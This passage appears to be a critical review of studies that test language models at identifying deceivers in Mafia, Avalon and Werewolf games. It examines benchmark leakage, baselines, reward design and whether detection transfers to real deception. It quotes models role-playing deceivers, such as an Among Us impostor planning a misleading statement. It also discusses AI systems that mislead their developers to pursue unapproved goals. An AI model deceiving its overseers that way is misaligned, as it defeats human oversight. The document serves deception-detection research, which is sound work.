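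The paper presents the other example as good reasoning, which seems too generous. GPT-4 suspected P2 and P7 because they voted for the same player on day 1. When they voted for different players on day 2, GPT-4 treated the change as further evidence, interpreting it as an attempt to deflect attention. If voting together and voting apart both count as signs of guilt, almost any pair of players would look suspicious. GPT-4 did also cite other players' comments and votes.

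GPT-4-Turbo gave similar explanations for wrong answers in *Hidden in Plain Text*. In the game where it named Elliot and River as mafiosi, it cited as evidence that Elliot had accused River and voted against him. Mafiosi rarely vote against each other, so this was a reason to doubt that the two were partners.

Yoo and Kim found no way to measure how often GPT-4's explanations were valid, and they accept that it may have produced them after reaching its answers. One workable method would be to split each explanation into separate factual claims and have raters check each claim against the log without knowing whether the final answer was right. This could give a second score, reported next to the exact matches. In the game with P4 and P6, GPT-4 would get full marks for the names but lose marks on the second score for claiming that P2 was a bystander.

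## How current models score

Most models in the tests described so far date from 2025 or earlier. The most detailed observer scores for newer models come from *AVCORP*, a corpus of 250 generated Avalon games that Saad and colleagues released in November 2026. They set aside 25 games to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which won Patel's Clocktower contest.

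The model has the viewpoint of the Investigator, one of the three good players, so four suspects remain. A random guess of two of them is right one time in six.

### Results on 25 unseen games

After every round, the model assessed each suspect and named the evil players. The table counts the answers from the last round of each game. The intervals are Wilson intervals, and the columns for games where the model correctly named one or neither of the evil players are derived from the paper's exact-match and F1 scores.

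| Model | Exact match, of 25 games | 95% interval | Named one | Named neither | Exact match, of the 10 five-round games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 52% to 86% | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 45% to 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 37% to 73% | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 30% to 67% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 | 52% to 86% | | | 8 |
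| Two names at random | 4.2 | | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

All of these models beat random naming, which would solve 12 or more games less than once in 3,000 tries. A stronger baseline is a guesser who rules out the pairs that contradict the missions and picks at random among the rest. This guesser would solve about 32% of the 250 games, or 8 in every 25. It would solve 12 or more, as DeepSeek did, about 7% of the time, and 14 or more, as Gemini did, about 1% of the time. DeepSeek may therefore have inferred little beyond what can be deduced from the missions.

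Most of the differences between the models are too small to trust. Opus solved two more games than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if it solved every game GPT-5.6 Sol did plus two others, a split that uneven would arise by luck half the time. Opus solved four more games than Gemini, and in the same best case, the probability is 12.5%. Only the six-game gap between Opus and DeepSeek could pass the usual 5% threshold, and only if DeepSeek solved no game that Opus missed. If it solved even one, the split would be seven to one, and a split that uneven would arise by luck 7% of the time. Saad and colleagues conclude that their trained model outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek, but 25 games are too few to support that conclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini.

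In 18 of the four large models' 40 combined failures (45%), the model named neither evil player. Random naming would miss both in only 20% of its failures. To miss both, a model has to accuse both innocent suspects and clear both evil ones, so these models often settled on a wrong account of the whole game instead of getting half of it right. Some of the 18 failures probably come from the same few games, in which the log was misleading for every model.

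### Why five-round games went badly

The four large models together succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at three-round games but only 20 of 40 at five-round games. Longer games may be harder in themselves, but the models may also do worse because the prompt includes only the latest three rounds of teams, votes and mission results, and only the latest round of discussion. By round 5, a model has no record of the first two missions unless its own notes from rounds 3 and 4 mention them.

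If a two-player mission that includes the Investigator fails in round 1, the failure proves that the other player is evil. A model that reads the whole log can find this proof at any time, but a model in this test has to keep copying the conclusion forward. GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 fell from 0.82 in round 3 to 0.55 in round 5. The model that wrote the corpus's reference answers named both evil players in all ten of the five-round games, but it could see the whole history, so its lead over the tested models is partly due to a difference in input. Running the same 25 games with the full log would cost little and would show how much of the drop comes from lost information.

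### How the games were made

A program generated these games, without people or models playing them. It first chose the sequence of mission results from 20 patterns, such as success, failure, success, failure, failure, and then picked leaders, teams and votes to fit. For example, if the pattern required a failure under a good leader, the program put at least one evil player on the team. Every proposed team was approved, so the logs contain no rejected proposals, which can be useful evidence in games between people.

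In a real game, an evil player decides whether playing a fail card is worth the suspicion it will bring. In *AVCORP*, the pattern sets this in advance, so an observer can learn little from when an evil player withholds a fail card. Mission results alone seldom identify both evil players, so an observer usually also needs the votes and the talk, both of which contain clues that a game between people would lack.

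Players on the proposed team always approve it, and the others vote by a formula based on suspicion scores. Each player's score starts at zero, rises by 1 for each failed mission they were on and falls by 0.3 for each successful one.

| Player outside the team | Chance of voting no |
|---|---|
| Good, and the team's scores add up to more than 2 | 60% |
| Good, and one member's score is above 1.5 | 40% |
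| Evil, and the whole team is good | 20% |
| Anyone else | 0% |

The first mission has two players, so after one failure the scores of any team add up to at most 2, and nobody's score is above 1.5. Under this formula, a good player can never vote no in the first two rounds. Any no vote in those rounds comes from an evil player and proves that the whole team is good. The second mission has three players, so a no vote in round 2 shows that the team is made up of the three good players and that the other two players are evil.

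Nothing in ordinary Avalon would lead a model to interpret a no vote this way, but a model trained on 225 of these games could learn to. The released games may not follow the formula exactly. An example prompt in the paper's appendix includes two no votes that the formula would not allow, and the first rounds of 25 games came from an earlier set annotated by people. Testing the detectors on votes alone would show whether any of them use this shortcut.

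### Speech written to a tactic

Language models wrote the players' dialogue, and every speaker received one of 37 tactics before each discussion. Ten tactics, such as sharing evidence, were only for good players, and 18, such as cherry-picking or "gaslighting", were only for evil ones. Players on either side could use the other nine, which included deflecting blame and vague filler.

Two good and two evil players speak in each of the 1,000 rounds, so each side makes 2,000 statements. The split below is derived from the tactic counts that Saad and colleagues publish.

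| Side | Tactics only that side may use | Shared tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,814 (91%) | 186 (9%) |
| Evil | 1,610 (80.5%) | 390 (19.5%) |

Anyone who could see the tactic labels would know the speaker's side for certain in 86% of statements. The tested models see only the words, but the statements were meant to match their labels. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether each statement showed its assigned tactic and corrected or replaced some of those that didn't. Evil players with a low skill rating were also supposed to give themselves away, for instance by contradicting themselves.

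The good players are unusually reliable too. Only 43 of their 2,000 statements are labeled with the tactics "honest mistake" or "sincere false belief". This doesn't mean that 98% of their accusations were right, since a good player who shares evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the human Mafia games, however, bystanders voted mostly for other bystanders, so an observer had to allow for a lot of sincere error.

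Another problem with *AVCORP* is that one model wrote all four speakers' lines at once, with everyone's role in its prompt. When a good player voices a suspicion, the prompt that produced the line already showed whether the suspicion was correct. If that information influenced the lines even slightly, an observer could score well by agreeing with whoever sounds most sensible. A tester could check this by comparing how often good players accuse someone evil after the first mission with the rate that the missions and votes would justify.

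The task is still not trivial, since the large models failed between 7 and 13 of the 25 games. But their successes may come from recognising how a language model writes a character it has been told is evil. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue may lack the hesitations, topic shifts and emotional cues of human deception, and suggest having people write new lines for the same tactics.

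### The reference answers are not a blind score

The corpus includes a reference answer for every round, and in 233 of the 250 games (93.2%) the last one names exactly the two evil players. This percentage is a poor estimate of the most a careful reader could work out, because the judge model that chose between candidate answers broke ties in favour of the true roles.

GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate answers for each round, using two different reasoning procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both on four pass-or-fail criteria. Both candidates passed all four in 79.1% of rounds, so a tie-break selected most of the reference answers.

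As an extreme case, suppose two candidate answers are each right 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and the judge picks a correct one whenever there is one. The selected answers would then be right 94% of the time, though GPT-5.4 never did better than 75%.

Saad and colleagues have some evidence that the real effect was smaller. Two annotators who did not know the roles compared 100 pairs of candidates, including 79 ties. They chose the same candidate in 76 of the ties, and the judge had made the same choice in all 76, so its preferences look reasonable to readers who couldn't see the answer. But the annotators judged the quality of the reasoning and did not name suspects, so their agreement doesn't show how accurate the candidates were before selection. Scoring each procedure's answers separately would show this, and asking the annotators to name the evil players would have given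 the corpus a human baseline.

The researchers also reviewed the games in which the last reference answer was wrong. In one, the answer contradicted the mission results, so they regenerated it under human supervision until it named the right pair. This changes only one game in 250, but a review limited to wrong answers can only raise the score.

### Training a small model

One trained version of Qwen3-8B solved as many games as Opus, although Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the four leading models. Saad and colleagues trained it in two stages on the other 225 games, first to imitate the reference answers and then with reinforcement learning, using 16 attempts at each prompt.

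The first set of rewards worked badly. The model could earn the maximum on two of its five parts without identifying anybody. For one of those parts, it only had to offer both an innocent and a guilty explanation for every suspect. The revised set rewarded the model for judging each suspect correctly and for rating evil players as more suspicious than good ones. One version of the detector learned only the reasoning, and another also learned to label each speaker's tactic.

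| Training | Exact match, reasoning only | Exact match, reasoning and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 48% |
| Imitation, before the original rewards | 36% (24% to 56%) | 52% |
| Imitation, then the original rewards | 33% (24% to 44%) | 48% |
| Imitation, before the revised rewards | 39% (36% to 44%) | 48% |
| Imitation, then the revised rewards | 64% (60% to 68%) | 72% |

The reasoning-only figures for trained models are averages of three runs, with the range in brackets, while each tactic figure comes from a single run. With the revised rewards, all three reasoning-only runs finished well above their scores after imitation training, so the improvement is probably real. Zhang and colleagues also found that small models get better at naming hidden roles when training rewards it directly.

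The 72% is less reliable. It is the score of the best of eight fully trained models, and the researchers chose that model by its score on these same 25 games, so some of its lead is probably luck. Scores varied widely by chance at the imitation stage. That stage doesn't use rewards, so the six reasoning-only runs repeated the same training, yet they solved between 6 and 14 games. That eight-game range is wider than the gap between Opus and DeepSeek.

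The trained model also had an advantage over the four large models because it was trained on games from the same program. It could learn the voting formula, the mission patterns and the phrasing that goes with each tactic. When most tactics belong to one side, learning to label them comes close to learning roles directly. The model's score is good evidence that a small model can learn to read *AVCORP* games, but not that it reads people as well as Opus does.

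### The same detectors on human games

Saad and colleagues tested whether the training transferred by running the Qwen detectors on the 20 human Avalon games that Stepputtis and colleagues had collected. They did not run the four large models on these games. The model names two of five suspects, so a random guess is right one time in ten.

Training did not consistently improve exact-match scores. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 40% of the games with the reasoning-only prompt and 20% with the tactic prompt. The trained versions averaged between 20% and 47%, depending on the training method. Imitation alone gave the highest average, 47%, and adding reinforcement learning with the original rewards lowered it to 30%. The detector that tied with Opus on generated games solved 7 of the 20 human games, or 35%.

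Every trained version had a higher F1 than the untrained model across all 82 rounds, but the trained versions also named more players. The next table therefore compares each F1 with the score for naming the same average number of suspects at random.

| Detector | Players named per round | F1 over all rounds | F1 for as many random names | Exact match, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning only | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 8 |
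| Imitation, before the original rewards, reasoning only | 2.18 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 9.3 |
| Revised rewards, reasoning only | 2.13 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 8 |
| Untrained, with tactics | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Original rewards, with tactics | 3.10 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Revised rewards, with tactics | 2.41 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 7 |
| Naming all five suspects | 5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

Training raised the reasoning-only detector's F1 from 0.46 to 0.60, but its lead over random naming rose only from about 0.17 to 0.18. Almost all of the F1 gain came from giving more names. The untrained model gave fewer names in early rounds, when there was little evidence, and this lowered its F1. When it named somebody, it was right 62.5% of the time, more often than any of the trained versions. There is stronger evidence that the tactic detector with revised rewards learned something that transfers, since its lead over random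 naming grew from 0.08 to 0.14.

A detector that named all five suspects every time would score 0.57, about as well as the trained models. The round-by-round improvement is therefore weak evidence that practice on generated games helps a model identify deceptive people. Asking every detector for exactly two names in each round would give a much clearer comparison.

### How open models respond to accusations

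The Werewolf test by Yang and colleagues covers 40 open models of up to 120 billion parameters. It also measures how an accusation changes a model's ratings, which a final list of names would not show. Each model rated the accuser and the accused, read the accusation, and then reported how far its opinion of each had moved, on another seven-step scale from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards wolf).

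A direct accusation moved the models' opinion of the accused towards wolf by an average of 0.98 steps when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. In both cases, the models also became less suspicious of the accuser. Prior trust in the accuser made the biggest difference to how far opinion of the accused shifted.

| Model's prior view of the accuser | All models, accuser a villager | All models, accuser a wolf | 30 billion parameters or more, accuser a wolf |
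|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.12 |

Yang and colleagues may be too harsh in taking the first row as a sign that models accept accusations from trusted players too easily. An observer with good reason to think the accuser is a villager should give the accusation some weight. Even an ideal observer would react equally to a trusted wolf and a trusted villager if nothing in the log distinguished them. In that case, the model made its mistake earlier, when it decided whom to trust. That mistake still has a large effect. Models above 10 billion parameters initially rate wolves only about 1.3 steps more suspicious than villagers, so if a step means the same on both scales, one accusation by a trusted wolf removes most of the difference.

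The results in the bottom row are harder to justify. Wolves have good reason to accuse villagers, so an accusation from a probable wolf should count slightly in the target's favour. But the smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, moved 0.30 steps towards believing the accusation and became less suspicious of the wolf who made it, even though they already distrusted that wolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters moved in the right direction for both the accuser and the accused, though only by 0.12 steps for the accused.

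Each model saw its own earlier rating before reporting the shift, which may have anchored its answer. The test includes no closed models such as Claude or Gemini. Running the test on the models that failed *AVCORP* games by accusing both innocent suspects would show whether they had trusted the wrong speaker.

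## Whether a correct answer shows that deception was detected

An observer test compares a model's answer with the list of roles, so a correct answer shows that the model identified the hidden team. Some researchers also count a correct answer as detecting deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* even defines everything a mafioso says as a lie.

### Role, lie, intention and habit

A test might claim to measure any of four things, and each requires the tester to know something different.

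| Claim | What the tester has to know | Fay in the sample game |
|---|---|---|
| Team membership | The roles | She is mafia. |
| A false statement | The facts and, for a lie, what the speaker believed | She says she was wrong about Ben, but she always knew he was a bystander. |
| An intention to mislead | What the speaker wanted others to believe | She remarks, fairly, that Eli only follows others, to turn Ana against him. |
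| A habit of deceiving | How the speaker behaves in many situations, including ones where honesty was an option | One game can't show this. |

A false statement, an intent to mislead and a deceiver's role can each occur without the others. A villager who misremembers a vote says something false without lying. In the full version of Avalon, Merlin hides what he knows, so a player on the good side intends to mislead. Wolves also often tell the truth. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collected statements from Werewolf games between language models to study knowing falsehoods, which it defines as statements a model makes while believing them to be false. The dataset includes 1,673 statements by players on the wolf side in which a judge model, given what the speaker knew, found no falsehood. This doesn't show how often wolves tell the truth, because the researchers chose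 equal numbers of each kind of statement.

In one Among Us game, an impostor who had just killed a crewmate planned in its private reasoning to make a "concise and misleading statement". It then suggested that everyone discuss which tasks were finished and who had been in which room. The judge correctly found no falsehood, but the impostor clearly meant to mislead. This may be the usual pattern, since *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that models playing Among Us mostly deceive by equivocating and tell few outright lies.

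A habit of deceiving is the hardest of the four to establish. The game assigns roles at random, so being a wolf is not evidence of how honest a player usually is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that when a language model plays a deceptive character, even its intention to deceive is unclear. The paper focuses on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and distinguishes it from a conditioned response, such as an opossum playing dead. A model prompted to play a wolf may simply be following instructions in what everyone knows is a game.

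Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour adapts. For example, a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it needs to go out, it probably isn't trying to influence what the owner believes. A tester could similarly replay a wolf's turn after the seer has publicly exposed it. If the wolf repeats the same denial word for word, whatever the other players already know, the denial looks more like a learned habit than a deliberate bluff.

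### What a role makes a player talk about

A detector can also identify a player's role from what they talk about, without noticing any deception. A seer, unlike an ordinary villager, has inspections to report. Cui and colleagues call this a role-topic confound. They measured it in 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 language models, which produced 5,404 usable daytime utterances.

A simple classifier was trained to tell groups of players apart using only short sequences of text characters. The last column is calculated from the number of utterances in each group.

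| Groups compared | Accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| All wolves and all good players | 85.7% | 65.9% |
| All wolves and ordinary villagers | 88.1% | 50.7% |
| Good players with special roles and ordinary villagers | 89.8% | 50.3% |

The classifier did best on the last comparison, which contains no wolves. Its 88% accuracy at separating wolves from villagers is therefore no evidence that it detected deception. All three figures are probably too high, because utterances from the same game could appear in both the training and test data.

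To reduce the confound, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 utterances) with ordinary villagers (1,791). They excluded the wolf king because he often imitates a special role. They then scored each utterance on 12 categories of words, such as words expressing certainty, by counting dictionary matches per 100 words. For each category, they fitted

$$Y_i = a_{m(i)} + \beta W_i + \lambda L_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

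where $Y_i$ is the score of utterance $i$, $a_{m(i)}$ is a baseline for the model that produced it, $W_i$ is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager, $L_i$ is the utterance's length, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between wolves and villagers after allowing for model and length.

Wolves used more words expressing certainty ($\beta = 0.074$), more expressing uncertainty (0.072), and fewer aggressive words (−0.122). Emotional intensification best separated the two groups, with a coefficient of 0.139, or about one extra match in every 700 words.

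That emotional signal depended on a single word, *tai*, which means "too". When the researchers removed it from the dictionary, the coefficient fell to 0.002, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.020. Removing any other keyword in the category made almost no difference. *Tai* often has little to do with emotion. One wolf used it to call two matching inspection reports too much of a coincidence, and a villager used it to call another player's vote too absurd. Without this check, the result would have looked like evidence that models become emotional when they lie.

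Human ratings provide better evidence that wolves sound different. Three people rated 392 utterances without knowing the speakers' roles. After the same adjustments, they rated wolves 0.42 points higher for over-explaining and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy, on a scale from 0 to 3. Wolves also scored higher for emotional emphasis and for talking about themselves. The raters' emotion scores correlated at only 0.16 with the dictionary's.

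Even these differences don't isolate lying. Wolves also know who their teammates are and want a different result from the other players. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any utterance was true. They also kept wolves who falsely claimed to be the seer in the sample, so some could still stand out by discussing inspections.

A further experiment shows that the prompt alone can change a model's speech. Six models wrote speeches for 200 moments in the games, using the same public conversation each time. For each moment, they wrote once as a villager, once as a wolf told to speak like a villager, and once as a wolf told to avoid suspicion. Wolves told to speak like villagers used 0.164 more words expressing certainty per 100 words than villagers did. The prompt did not name the wolf's teammates, so the extra certainty did not come from inside knowledge. A detector could learn to recognise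 how models write when a prompt calls them wolves, but this would not help it identify a deceiver without such a prompt.

Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to judge whether single utterances came from a wolf or a villager. The test had 240 of each, so guessing would score 50%. The judges first read two wolf utterances and two villager utterances by the same model, taken from other games.

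| Judge | No examples | Two examples of each role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen | 52.9% | 68.8% |
| GLM | 60.8% | 70.2% |

With examples, all five judges did better than chance. An accuracy of 60% to 70% on one short speech is respectable, because an observer normally has a whole game to read. But the judges were partly matching style, since the prompt asked which set of samples the utterance resembled more. Without examples, GPT-oss identified only 15% of the wolf utterances and attributed nearly all the others to villagers.

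The wolf style also varies from one model to another. In a separate test, classifiers trained on one model's speech correctly classified 95.9% of the utterances they had trained on but only 52.7% of other models' utterances. The first figure is inflated because it comes from the training data, but the second is close to what guessing would achieve.

### Whether models deceive better than people

*Hidden in Plain Text* uses detection rates to compare how well models and people deceive. GPT-4o played 35 games of Mafia, each with ten players, two of them mafia, under the same rules as the human games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected. Each player could decide when to speak. The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, then read transcripts of these games and 28 of the human ones, cut off at the end of each day. The table shows how often it named at least one mafioso.

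| Log ends on | Model-played games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |

The detector named both mafiosi in 8% of the games played by language models and 13% of those played by people. The researchers conclude that model mafiosi blend in better, and that language models are therefore better than people at deceiving in conversation.

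The six-point difference is weak evidence, because a gap that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time, even if every log came from a separate game. The gap also comes mostly from day 1. From day 2 onwards, the detector found a mafioso in 62% of the model-played logs and 64% of the human ones, and on day 4 it did better on the model-played logs. Random guessing also does slightly better on the human games, which had fewer players on average.

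Even a large and reliable gap could have other explanations. The model-played games contain far more text, about 29,500 words per game (269 messages of about 110 words each), compared with about 430 in the human games (73 messages of about six words each). The researchers considered whether the long transcripts had overwhelmed the detector, and rejected this because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each new day also adds votes and deaths, which could raise accuracy even if the extra talk made the task harder.

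A detector compares players with one another, so it will miss mafiosi more often if the bystanders sound suspicious. In one model-played game, it flagged a bystander called Ronny partly for hinting that others were steering the conversation. The researchers take this mistake as a sign of how well the mafiosi imitated bystanders, but Ronny may instead have sounded like a mafioso. When GPT-4o writes every player's lines, the two sides could be hard to tell apart just because all the players share its phrasing.

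GPT-4-Turbo, the detector, may also be better at reading short human messages than long speeches by GPT-4o, or it may have memorized the human games, which were published with the players' roles. The human mafiosi earned nothing extra for winning, so they may not have tried very hard.

The best control would put people and models in the same games, with one human and one model mafioso in each, and compare how often detectors named each. The number of players, the votes and the other players' behaviour would then be the same for both. Everyone should also have the same limit on message length, because six-word messages would otherwise reveal who was human. Several detectors should read every game, including models from other companies and people who did not play. If they all missed the model mafiosi more often than the human ones, a quirk of GPT-4-Turbo could no longer explain the result.

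Rewriting the existing transcripts in one plain style would take less work and would show whether the gap depends on wording, although it might also remove some of the deception. Either study would need many more games, because reliably detecting a six-point gap takes nearly a thousand games of each kind when there is one log per game and the groups are unpaired.

### Labels for individual statements

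A tester can try to label each statement if role labels can't show who lied. *WOLF* does this in eight-player Werewolf games between language models, with four villagers, two wolves, a seer and a doctor. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the facts, changed the subject or made something up. The other players record whether they think it was deceptive and how suspicious they are of the speaker.

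These labels can help answer questions that a list of roles can't, such as which kinds of deception go unnoticed and whether suspicion falls on statements or only on people. But the speakers' own labels differ little between the two sides.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) |

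A villager has no secret role to hide, so a rate of 71% suggests that the models labeled ordinary caution "deceptive". According to the paper, villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving something out. A seer who waits a day before revealing an inspection result also withholds information, but does so to help the village.

The paper's figures also conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with wolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, but the table covers 324 statements and gives a rate of 76% for wolves. At the paper's reported average of 32.4 statements per game, the table probably covers about ten games instead of the stated 100.

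The other players judged these statements poorly. The paper reports their accuracy as 52%, although its counts give 57%. Calling every statement deceptive would have scored 72%. The paper concludes that fabrications are easier to catch than omissions, but its table shows the opposite. Players flagged as deceptive 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of statements that speakers considered honest, and 40.1% of fabrications. The rate for fabrications is uncertain because there were only 28.

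The main problem is that the answer key consists of models' reports about themselves, which a larger sample would not fix. A model asked whether it has just deceived someone may report a motive it never had, and the question may change how it plays. *WOLF* acknowledges that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may affect play. Yang and colleagues avoid the labels by measuring how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs, which shows the accusation's influence but not whether it was a lie.

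A firmer method is to compare each statement with what the speaker knew. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* for 2,360 utterances from videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version of Werewolf with a single night. They recorded who did what during the night. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled an utterance true if the speaker's knowledge implied it, false if that knowledge implied the opposite, and neutral otherwise. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 96.6% of them.

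These labels separate lies from mistakes. A villager's sincere but wrong accusation counts as neutral because it is a guess, while a wolf who accuses someone she knows is a villager is saying something false on purpose. The labels can also record a lie that happens to be true. In this game, a wolf's card can change hands at night without her knowing. If she then denies being a wolf, she believes she is lying, but the denial is correct.

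Most utterances were neutral, including over 90% of questions. Even when players declared their own role, only 18.9% of their statements were false in the novices' recordings, compared with 51.6% in the experienced players'. Much of what a deceiver says can't be labelled as a lie, even by someone who knows everything that happened. GPT-4o correctly labelled 74% of the novices' utterances, but only 28% of those that were definitely true or false. It is an old model, so this result is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current systems can do. The labels also don't record intention, so a true statement made to mislead is still labelled true.

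Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested the effect of using role labels in place of lie labels. They trained three classifiers on the human Mafia games, marking every message by a mafioso as deceptive, and tested the classifiers on Avalon-NLU, where about 18% of messages are labelled as some type of lie. If evil players wrote a third of all the Avalon-NLU messages, nearly half of their messages are not labelled as lies.

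The classifiers did no better than guessing when tested on a different game. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on truthful and deceptive messages, was between 47% and 50%, and guessing gives 50%. Some reached 82% ordinary accuracy by calling every message truthful. The change of game may explain part of the failure, but the training labels were also wrong whenever a mafioso told the truth.

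Clay and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, first on each message alone and then with all the earlier messages. The last two rows are derived from their figures.

| | Message alone | With earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Deceptive messages caught | 74% | 26% |
| Truthful messages called deceptive | 70% | 21% |

The earlier messages mainly made Gemini less suspicious of everyone and hardly improved its ability to tell lies from truthful messages, although the paper presents the rise in accuracy as evidence that context helps. Only evil players' messages can be labeled as lies in the answer key, so the key wrongly counts a bluff by Merlin as truthful. Clay and colleagues found it hard to label the messages.

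### From games to other kinds of deception

The argument for using observer tests as evidence about real deception rests partly on the games' known roles and clear incentives, which drew researchers to them. Deceivers also have to keep up their story under questioning, and the conversations are long enough for a claim on the first day to conflict with a vote on the third. Most collections of isolated true and false statements lack this back-and-forth.

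One argument against generalizing from these games to everyday deception is that the players have all agreed to allow lying. A liar therefore has little to feel guilty about and nothing to lose but the game. Listeners are also on their guard, whereas a fraud victim usually doesn't suspect a lie. Finally, the rules produce firm evidence, such as a failed mission, of a kind that is rare in ordinary life.

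The model is also usually told how many deceivers there are, which makes false accusations look rarer than they would be elsewhere. Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly accuses 10% of honest people. In a ten-player game with two deceivers, it will accuse on average 1.6 deceivers and 0.8 honest players, so two thirds of its accusations will be right. Among 1,000 people of whom ten are deceivers, it will accuse on average eight deceivers and 99 honest people, so only about 7% of its accusations will be right. A test that always includes two deceivers can't reveal this problem, because the model can never answer that nobody is lying.

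For AI systems, the difference in motive may matter most. A model playing a wolf has been told to deceive, while safety researchers worry about a system that misleads its developers to pursue a goal they did not give it. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on role-play might also work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can assume this without testing them on examples of it. Such examples are scarce because identifying them requires knowing what a model believes and intends. Kang and colleagues warn against using models trained on their games in hiring or forensic interrogation.

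Still, a narrow test can expose a weakness. If a model can't connect a player's claim with a vote that contradicts it, even when it knows that exactly two players are lying, there is little reason to trust it with a harder case. Before drawing that conclusion, a tester has to check that the model understood the rules and that the log contained enough evidence. A good score supports a much weaker conclusion, because the model may have relied on topic, style, leakage or the side-specific tactics that Saad and colleagues built into *AVCORP*. It may also have reached the right names through faulty reasoning, as GPT-4 did in one of Yoo and Kim's games.

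Testing the same models on games and on deception outside games would give convincing evidence of transfer. The truth in the outside cases would need to be verified, as it is in the seven best datasets in the Deception Archive, and many cases should contain no deceiver. They should also include honest people who are mistaken, nervous or keeping a legitimate secret, to show whether the models confuse them with liars.

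Stronger models will tend to do better on both tests simply because they read better. To account for this, the tester should also measure how well each model reads equally long documents that contain no deception, then check whether, among models that read equally well, game scores still predict success at finding deceivers. This would take many models, because with only 20, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

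A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on game logs and another on an equal amount of logical puzzles. If the first copy improved more than the second at finding deceivers outside games, without falsely accusing honest people more often, it would have learned something about deception from the games.

For AI systems, the cases from outside games should be transcripts in which nobody told the model to deceive, and in which the false statement disappears when the situation is replayed without the motive to deceive. So far, Clay and colleagues and Saad and colleagues have tested transfer only from one set of games to another. Clay and colleagues got poor results, and Saad and colleagues got mixed ones.
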